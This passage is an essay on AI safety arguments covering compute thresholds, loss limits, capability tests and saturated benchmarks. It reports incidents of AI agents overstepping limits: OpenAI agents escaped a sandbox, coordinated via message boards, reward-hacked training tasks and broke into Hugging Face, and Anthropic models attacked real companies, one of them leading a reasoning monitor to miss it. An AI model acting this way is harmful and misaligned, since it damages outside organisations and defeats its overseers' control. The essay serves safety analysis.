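That month OpenAI was measuring how well one of its internal research models could find and exploit security flaws. The model was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company sold to the public. Only a few employees used the research model, and OpenAI never intended to release it. The company had trained it to be persistent and to cooperate with other agents, which are copies of a model that work on tasks by themselves.

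OpenAI ran agents based on both models through a test called ExploitGym. It kept them in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet and the company's other systems. It also switched off some of the usual safeguards so the results would reflect the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to exploit flaws in the test software, but some looked for the answers instead. They got out of the sandbox, inferred that the answers might be on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and broke into it. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level control over several groups of machines.

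The trouble had begun in the spring, in a shared service from which agents could fetch software packages:

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Tried to reach the internet during training; began leaving each other notes in the shared service | – |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the service | Around this time, an internal team noticed notes and forbidden internet access |
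| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the service | Received an automatic alert and traced it to ExploitGym; on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Took it offline, rebuilt it with some fixes and resumed its cyber tests |
| 8–9 July | Set up a new message board and reached the internet again | – |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | – |
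| 19 July | Gained high-level access to OpenAI's own systems | Received another alert and stopped the tests |

OpenAI did not detect the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI system had broken in, without knowing whose it was. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 separate events. On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Agents' activity inside OpenAI triggered an alert on 19 July, but staff following it up did not find the connection to the breach until 20 July. They told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

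OpenAI had not published an argument that this model was too unfinished to be dangerous. But people make that argument about systems like this one, a prototype that few people use and no customer will ever see. The decision of 27 June is easier to understand if the staff on call thought of the run as a test whose effects would stay inside the laboratory. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

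The agents were supposed to lack a way out, but they obtained one in all the ways that the third condition rules out. They found a tool in the shared service, which gave them a path to the internet. They also helped each other. When one agent found login credentials for Hugging Face, it posted them on the message board, where agents in other test runs could pick them up. An assessment of what one copy of the model could do alone would not have covered this cooperation.

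Further training had also contributed, and by July it had given the prototype practice at getting round obstacles. OpenAI reviewed its records and found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for doing this in unintended ways. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and got full credit. During one of the training runs behind the research model, agents probed the systems around them increasingly often. Some of the model's training also took place while the first message board was in use.

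The test gave the agents a reason to look for a way out. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could spend longer reasoning were also more likely to join in. OpenAI had allowed some of them far more reasoning than its customers can buy, to find the limit of the agents' abilities.

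The damage was far from catastrophic. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data, and the agents took only limited internal data from Hugging Face. The incident therefore does not refute a claim that the model could not kill large numbers of people, but it does show that a prototype can seriously harm outsiders during a test.

It also bears on the disagreement between Goertzel and Bostrom. At first sight it favours Goertzel, because there was no treacherous turn. The agents misbehaved openly for weeks before they did any serious harm, and when they tried to trick the software that graded them, they were, in OpenAI's words, "highly explicit" about it in their written reasoning. Developers are supposed to learn from clumsy early attempts like these, but nobody connected the signs, and the tests resumed two days after OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over the shared service.

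### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's main defence is that the models were running without the safeguards that protect its customers. These include filters that block dangerous requests, standing instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks systems outside its task, and found that adding the instructions and software from its products could cut the rate of such attacks more than a hundredfold. In early experiments, the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. The company also estimates that its new system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

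This is a good answer to a customer who wonders whether the product will do the same thing. The case of GPT-5.6 Sol strengthens it. Agents based on that model also ran code on a Hugging Face server and copied some private data, though they played a smaller part than the research model. They differed from the version on sale mainly in lacking safeguards and in how OpenAI had set them up for the test, so the safeguards probably matter a great deal. But because these agents were otherwise much like the product, the incident cannot be explained by a peculiarity of the prototype.

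The reply is a much weaker defence of how OpenAI tests its models. To find out the most a model can do, a company has to switch off its safeguards. Every powerful model will therefore spend part of its development with its abilities in place and its safeguards off. During that time, outsiders depend on the sandbox and the people watching it to protect them, and both failed in July.

The figures are also only partly reassuring. OpenAI designed the new test after the incident, when it knew what to look for. And a hundredfold reduction may not be enough for a company that runs models on this scale. If one run in 1,000 would lead to a break-in without safeguards, one in 100,000 would with them, or about ten in every million runs. OpenAI examined millions of runs in its investigation.

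With this reply, OpenAI dropped the inability argument for this kind of hacking and moved to a control argument, which relies on safeguards. In line with this change, the company is extending the monitoring of models' reasoning to training and testing. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. That rule would probably have stopped the ExploitGym run of 27 June.

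### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's agents had to break out of their sandbox, but somebody had left the one for Anthropic's models open. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs and reported three break-ins in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth, from January. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

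All four happened in exercises built by the same outside company, Irregular. Each model had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and got into a database. In its reasoning it noted that the company was real, but it carried on.
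- **Claude Mythos 5** published malicious software in a public software library. The software was available for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
- **An internal research model**, about as capable as Mythos 5, could not reach its target, scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one of them. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
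- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

The early version of Opus 4.6 and the research model were unfinished or experimental, while Anthropic later released the other two models. This difference in status had no obvious effect. The three models in Anthropic's first report did not need great skill, because they relied on basic techniques and well-known weaknesses. A developer could have argued correctly that they lacked advanced hacking ability, and the affected companies would have been no safer.

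At first Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had apparently taken the real internet for part of the exercise. It later withdrew this account and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote. Its researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the incident without the context, and the copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. When the researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 kept attacking until the evidence was unmistakable. The research model may have stopped by chance, since it usually continued when they reran it from earlier points.

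These findings also weaken one part of OpenAI's reply. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeated the claim that it was in a simulation so often that the monitor accepted it. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour. OpenAI's agents had reasoned openly, so monitoring their reasoning would have worked well in July, but a company can't count on the next model doing the same.

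The January break-in weakens the argument from a clean record. METR's confidence in Opus 4.6 rested partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. By then, an early version of the model had already broken into other organisations' systems, but Anthropic did not find out until August.

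## The argument from the amount of training compute

Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much computing power it will take, and can use that figure to argue that the model is not yet dangerous without needing access to it. Models trained with more computing power have generally been more capable, so a model trained with less than a certain amount is probably too weak to be dangerous and doesn't need close examination. Several governments have written this reasoning into law, and Anthropic once used a version of it to decide when to repeat its safety tests.

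The usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that go into training a model. For pretraining, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6ND

N is the number of parameters, another name for the weights, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. As the model reads a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations, which makes six per parameter per token. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text therefore needs

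6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Many recent models use only some of their parameters to process each token, and for these models N is the number used per token. The compute for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing them well, is calculated separately.

### Thresholds in law and company policy

| Rule | Threshold | Consequence of crossing it |
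|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Regulators presume "systemic risk"; the developer must test the model and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | The developer must publish a transparency report on the model |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | The developer must meet safety requirements |
| US executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in 2025 | 10²⁶ FLOP | The developer had to report the training run to the government |
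| Anthropic's safety policy of 2023, since replaced | Fourfold rise in effective compute | Anthropic had to test again for dangerous abilities |

The 400-billion-parameter model is well over the European threshold but uses about a third of the compute that would bring it under California's law. Its developer could reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations by training a 667-billion-parameter model on 25 trillion tokens.

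Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide to SB 53, explains that California's compute total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. The heaviest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review. The figure for New York comes from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology news service.

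Anthropic's old rule used effective compute, which adjusts raw compute for better training methods. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP with that method counts as 2 × 10²⁵. In 2023, Anthropic therefore already allowed for the main weakness of a fixed threshold.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper, gives four reasons why compute is useful to regulators. Compute is detectable, since a large training run needs a building full of chips and a great deal of electricity. It is also excludable, since a government can keep chips from someone but can't do the same with a published idea. It can be measured, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips.

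California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as reproduced by Public.Law, similarly directs officials who review the definitions each year to aim for ones that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. A direct measure of danger would meet none of these criteria, because someone would have to build and test the model first.

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute is the best available first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look, but a poor way to decide what safeguards those models need. They think regulators should use other tools for that, such as tests of the model itself. Compute worked reasonably well as a filter at the start. When the US government set the threshold in its October 2023 executive order at 10²⁶ operations, no publicly known model had used that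 much, so the order would have covered the next generation of models but not existing ones.

This defence does little to help a developer who wants to argue that a model is safe because it falls below a threshold. A doctor who screens only patients over 50 has not shown that younger patients are healthy. Heim and Koessler's filter is meant to save effort, on the assumption that most of the danger lies above the threshold, and it produces no evidence about any particular model below it.

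Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, doubted even that assumption. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect guide to risk. They disagree with Hooker mainly about whether it is good enough to be useful, which depends on how fast the relationship changes.

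### How better methods move the line

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the speed of the change. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, and assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from more compute, and b stands for the quality of the training methods. To find k, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family differ in size but share the same methods. This gave an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b had been rising by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability was therefore falling each year by a factor of

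e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ after

ln 10 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years

and less than 3 × 10²⁴ after two. A model could thus match one that was over California's threshold sixteen months earlier while staying below even the European one. Under Anthropic's old rule, a company that never increased its raw compute would still have had to retest about every nine months.

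The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Each Llama family had only four models, and the estimates ranged from no improvement to a factor of 50, so the drop from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ could take as little as seven months or never happen. The scale also measures general performance on benchmarks, many of them in mathematics and reasoning, so the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability may fall faster or more slowly.

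*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10²⁶. A regulator who wants to watch only the few most advanced models therefore has to raise the compute threshold, while one who wants to catch every model with a dangerous level of ability has to lower it as better methods let models reach that level with less compute. The second aim fits the "not yet dangerous" argument better, since a model that could help someone build a weapon remains dangerous after a rival overtakes it.

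### Ability that the total leaves out

Some ways of making a model more capable add little or nothing to its training compute. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute of pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. California's law counts fine-tuning towards its compute threshold, but adding 1 per cent to the total will rarely push a model over it, however much the model has learned. Reinforcement learning can take far more compute, but a model's gains from it may depend little on the size of the pretraining run. Ho and colleagues found that every model to set a new high on their scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Developers train these models, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering.

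Reasoning models also benefit from the compute people use to run them after training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model trained below a threshold might, with enough compute at run time, become as powerful as models above it. This compute is tiny next to that used in training. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the 400-billion-parameter model needs about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to write a million tokens of reasoning. Its training took 45 million times as much. A user could have it reason a thousand times longer about an important problem and still use only about 1/45,000 of the training compute.

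According to the same paper, though, a model of GPT-4's level probably could not make good use of 100,000 times its normal compute. Even so, run-time compute seems to have mattered in the Hugging Face incident, where agents with more room to reason were more likely to use the forbidden message board. A rule based on run-time compute would have to track how people use a model, which nobody can determine before training.

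Distillation is another way to get a capable model with a low compute total. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model picks up much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. The small model's total doesn't include the compute used to train the large one. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate for this reason, so it doesn't include what developers can save through distillation.

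*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) examines such gaps and recommends closing them rather than abandoning thresholds, mainly because compute is an easy, though imperfect, way to identify possibly dangerous systems in advance. This position was reasonable while the most capable models still exceeded the thresholds.

### Kaplan's disclosure

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Many used considerably less. He explained that better algorithms had contributed more than compute to the recent growth in capabilities. A LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), adds that the figure includes reinforcement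 learning, so the low totals are not the result of leaving that stage out.

A model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations is not a "frontier model" under California's law, so its developer does not have to publish a transparency report on it. Anthropic reports on its models under its own policy anyway, but a less careful company could choose not to. Kaplan also thought that a developer could stay at the frontier in future without any single training run above 10²⁶ operations, even if it did nothing to slow its research. The company would still need a lot of compute for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, but the size of one run would be a poor guide to the resulting model's capabilities.

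The disclosure covers "most" models, so the largest ones could be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, had used more than 10²⁶, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 had used less. If the guess about Opus is right, the early version of Opus 4.6 that broke into outside systems in January was below the threshold.

backslashN saw the news as very bad for proposed international agreements that would monitor large computing clusters, since a secret project might need less compute than their designers had assumed. Nesov answered that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities take. Suppose Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and methods have since become three times as efficient. Another developer would still need 10²⁶ to match it, and more to match its successors.

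机器之心 reports that Anthropic has called since June 2026 for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that this would burden smaller companies. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that the leading models use about 10²⁷ FLOPs, a hundred times as much, so the rule would cover much weaker systems. Kaplan's figures, published four days after Sacks spoke, undercut that comparison for most of Anthropic's models. A revenue test like California's would also spare small companies. The larger problem is that lowering the threshold tenfold makes up for only about 15 months of progress at sixfold yearly gains.

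### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

If better methods keep making compute a worse guide, a regulator could measure the results of pretraining instead of its inputs. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed doing this with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

At each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The perplexity is e raised to the loss. If a model always gave the right token a probability of one half, its loss would be 0.69 and its perplexity 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely tokens every time. A lower loss means better prediction, whether the improvement comes from more compute or better algorithms.

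Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on some of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

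Loss has some advantages over compute as a limit. It reflects improvements in algorithms, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. It also keeps falling after models reach the top score on ordinary tests. Kaplan agreed that loss was an excellent research tool but had three objections to using it as a limit.

One is that loss does not register what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Kaplan illustrated this with OpenAI's own models, scored on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one number:

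| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Similarly, the loss stayed at 0.279 across three successive versions of Claude Sonnet while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

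Developers could also make the loss look worse with almost no downside. For example, they might change how they end the pretraining run, or train partly towards a goal other than predicting the next token. Neither change need make the finished model worse, and customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss. A company that wanted to score badly on a broad test of abilities would have to sell a worse product or cheat, and auditors would be more likely to catch cheating than a manipulated loss.

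Kaplan's last objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. A badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat, as it did with some of OpenAI's agents. Kaplan offered some evidence that stronger pretraining makes models behave better. In automated audits of four recent Claude models, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan called this evidence preliminary, and it is weak. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved well because it suspected a test. OpenAI has found that models with a lower loss can do more without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

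Loss per token is also difficult to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If one company's model divides the same text into 30 per cent more tokens, its loss per token is 23 per cent lower even though it predicts the text no better. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would fix this, provided the companies could agree on a text that none of them had trained on.

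Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of what finished models can do, how well they evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. This is more sensible than relying on loss alone, but it gives up much of the simplicity that attracted lawmakers to compute. Most of these measurements can't be made until the model exists.

### What a predicted loss says about abilities

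Developers can forecast a model's loss quite accurately before they train it, by fitting a curve to smaller models. These curves are called scaling laws, and Kaplan was the lead author of a well-known paper on them in 2020. Researchers at DeepMind published this one in 2022:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

The formula gives a loss of 1.82 for 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. With ten times the compute, divided evenly between more parameters and more text, the loss falls to 1.78. The constants depend on the text and the training methods, so newer models follow different curves, and these losses are not comparable with OpenAI's. But such a forecast still lets a developer predict how strong a model will be in general after pretraining, and a loss well below the forecast would be a good reason to stop and test.

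A developer cannot infer from the loss what the model will be able to do. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a dangerous skill may affect very little of it. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 100,000, and learning it raises the probability the model gives to the right token from 1 per cent to 99 per cent. The average loss falls by less than 0.00005. OpenAI's loss has lately been falling by more than 3,000 times that amount each year, so nobody would notice the skill's effect on the loss curve.

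Small improvements can also suddenly make a model able to finish long tasks. If a task has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, it completes the task about once in 200 attempts. At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds 6 times in 10. A hacking attempt or a laboratory procedure may consist of many such steps, although a model that notices and corrects its mistakes will improve less abruptly.

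In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's reaction to OpenAI's chart: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once the loss on OpenAI's code reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be and says developers may not be testing for them yet. OpenAI's strongest internal model in November 2026 had a loss of 0.732. If the loss keeps falling at the pace Cotra and Denain measured, it will reach 0.70 in about two and a half months.

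## Tests of dangerous abilities and what a failed test proves

Developers cannot tell from training compute or loss which abilities a model has, so they test for the dangerous ones directly. They give the model tasks that resemble parts of an attack. If the model fails, they argue that it could not carry out the attack or help anyone else do so.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), wrote this argument out for hacking in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They chose hacking because experts already know a lot about how such attacks happen. At each step they make an assumption that lets them replace a broad claim with a narrower one, until they reach a claim that a test can check.

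### From a feared attack to a test score

The developer wants to show that releasing the model creates no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. Goemans and colleagues divide attacks into conventional ones, which resemble past attacks, and novel ones. A developer can list conventional attacks and test for them, but can't write tests for attacks that nobody has thought of. For novel attacks, the developer therefore promises to monitor how people use the model, revise the safety case if something new turns up, and take the model offline in an emergency. This is a control argument, and it assumes that the developer will notice the harm in time and be willing to withdraw a profitable product. Goemans and colleagues list both assumptions as points where the case could fail. The worry about noticing is realistic, since OpenAI did not detect its own agents' attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

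For conventional attacks, the developer draws up risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a person with technical training but no hacking expertise uses the AI to find and exploit flaws in the computers that run critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the AI cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". This approach assumes that the risk models leave out nothing important. Governments keep some methods of attack secret, so Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers consult national security agencies.

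The argument is that a developer needs to test only the easiest risk models, because an AI that cannot help with a simple attack is unlikely to help with a sophisticated one. That would be a safe inference about a person, but it assumes that what is easy for people is also easy for AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes AI abilities as "jagged" compared with human ones. A model might be very bad at talking its way past a receptionist and still find flaws in code that most professionals would miss.

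Proxy tasks are harmless tasks that stand in for a real attack. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. One set tests whether the AI can find flaws, and another tests whether it can exploit them. The developer should set the pass marks by measuring how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same exercises with only an internet search. This approach assumes that an AI that fails the exercises would also fail in a real attack. Developers have a commercial reason to pick exercises that their model will fail, and a separate score for each skill may not show what the model can do by combining them.

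A proxy task can support an inability argument only if it is no harder than the real attack. Capture-the-flag exercises meet this condition in some ways. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, criticizes them for being too simple and rarely including defenders who watch for intruders. These faults make a model's failure more reassuring, because a model that cannot break into a simple, unguarded system will probably struggle with a guarded one, but they also make success a poor guide to what the model could do in the real world.

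In another way the exercises are too hard, because they usually have one fixed target, while a criminal can move on to another. When Anthropic's internal research model could not reach its assigned target, it broke into a real system instead, which the exercise would have counted as a failure.

The developer then runs the tests. In some, a person works with the AI through a chat window, and in others the AI works as an agent, with or without hints. Goemans and colleagues want both kinds of test, because an attacker with some programming skill might build an agent that hacks better than the attacker could with the AI's advice. This approach assumes that the testers have covered the ways attackers would use the AI.

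Finally, the developer infers from low scores that the model lacks the ability. This inference is valid only if the testers brought out everything the model can do and the model did not deliberately underperform. Goemans and colleagues assume without evidence that these are the only two ways a test can understate a model's ability. They also treat each claim in the argument as either true or false, and suggest that later versions attach a probability to each one.

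### How much a run of failures rules out

Even if all these assumptions hold, a model that has failed every attempt may still succeed on the next. Let p be the chance that it succeeds on any one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The usual upper limit on p is the value that would make such a run of failures only 5 per cent likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

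p ≈ 3/n

If the true chance of success were any higher, the testers would have seen at least one success more than 95 per cent of the time.

| Failures in a row | Highest chance of success per attempt not excluded |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The approximation 3/n is too high when n is very small, so the table gives exact figures. METR normally gives a model six runs at each task. A model that fails all six could still have more than a one in three chance of succeeding on the next run.

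One hundred failures sound conclusive, but they cannot exclude a 3 per cent chance of success. An attacker with such a model who also tried 100 times would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The attacker needs only one success, so the developer has to test far more often than the attacker will try. To show that 10,000 attempts have less than a 1 per cent chance of even one success, a developer would need about 3 million failures in a row. Nobody runs that many tests. This matters more for attacks that are easy to repeat. A program can try thousands of passwords or websites at almost no cost, while someone growing a pathogen might spend weeks on one attempt.

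The formula also sets the upper limit too low, which favours the developer. It treats repeated attempts at the same task as independent, and they are not. METR reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, given tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose a model fails ten different tasks six times each. If these count as 60 independent failures, the upper limit is 5 per cent. But if the model either can or cannot do each task, the testers have only ten independent observations, and the upper limit on the share of such tasks it can do is 26 per cent. A prompt that doesn't suit the model could also spoil all 60 attempts, and repeating them would not reveal the problem.

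Testers can learn more by recording how far each attempt got. Stalling at the second step of a long attack every time is stronger evidence that a model lacks the ability than zero successes alone. But a model that gets most of the way may need only a small gain in reliability per step to start finishing. If it gets each of 32 steps right 90 per cent of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes the attack in about 3 per cent of attempts, so ten attempts would most likely show no successes.

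### Tests that models have outgrown

These calculations all start from a test the model fails. In 2026, developers and outside evaluators began to run out of such tests. A test is saturated when models score so high on it that it no longer shows an upper limit to their ability.

METR's measurements show how this happens. The group times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same ones. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it would complete half the time. To find it, METR fits a curve that can be written as

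P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

METR can determine h only if it has tasks both shorter and longer than h. If most of its tasks take eight hours or less, a model with a horizon of 16 hours and one with a horizon of 64 will both do well. With b equal to 1, they would succeed on eight-hour tasks 67 and 89 per cent of the time. If a tester tried ten such tasks once each, the weaker model would succeed on exactly eight about 20 per cent of the time and the stronger about 22 per cent. That result would barely help the tester tell them apart, even though the stronger model can handle projects four times as long.

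METR was close to this position in early 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that there were few very long tasks, and that METR had only estimates of how long a person would take on many of them. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR researcher David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

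The top of that interval, 66 hours, is more than one and a half working weeks, though a company could have quoted the bottom to show that Opus 4.6 was far from doing a week's work alone. An argument that a model lacks an ability depends only on the top, and a saturated test doesn't set a reliable upper limit.

In May METR put an early version of the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, again with a wide interval, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In June, shortly before Anthropic released Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, chosen to get a quick upper limit on the model's ability, but could not find one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had previously solved in METR's tests.

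METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to "fully and reliably" automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions and, in a more open-ended research task, concentrate on the wrong measures of success. METR also relied on the abilities of earlier models, the trend, and a little information from Anthropic. The conclusion may well have been right, but it was no longer inferred from a failed test. METR acknowledged that it would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic to be more confident.

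In METR's regular update for November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found the results of little use at best. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

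Models still score well below the maximum on some tests. A developer could use these results to argue that a model cannot yet choose good research directions, and so cannot replace a research team. The argument would be weaker for dangers that require little judgement. Hacking is one example, because an attempt to break into a computer either succeeds or fails, so developers can grade it automatically and train models to do it.

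Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that the time a task takes a person is an uneven guide to how hard it is for an AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This weakens a developer's argument that a dangerous project is beyond a model because it would take a person ten times as long as anything the model can do. The gap in difficulty may be large or small, and the developer can't tell which without testing the model on tasks of that length.

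The same has happened with hacking tests. OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. According to noze's review of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, it scored 39 per cent on a second version OpenAI had, which used flaws from the previous three months. The model scored 42.4 per cent on ExploitGym, the test from which OpenAI's agents had escaped in July.

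The new version is useful for comparing models, because a better one can still score higher, but it is much less useful for showing that a model is safe. A model that can exploit 39 per cent of recent flaws can do a great deal of harm, since an attacker can choose which flaws to use. A test can no longer show that a model is safe once the model passes the score at which danger might begin, which may be far below 100 per cent.

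### The UK's simulated networks

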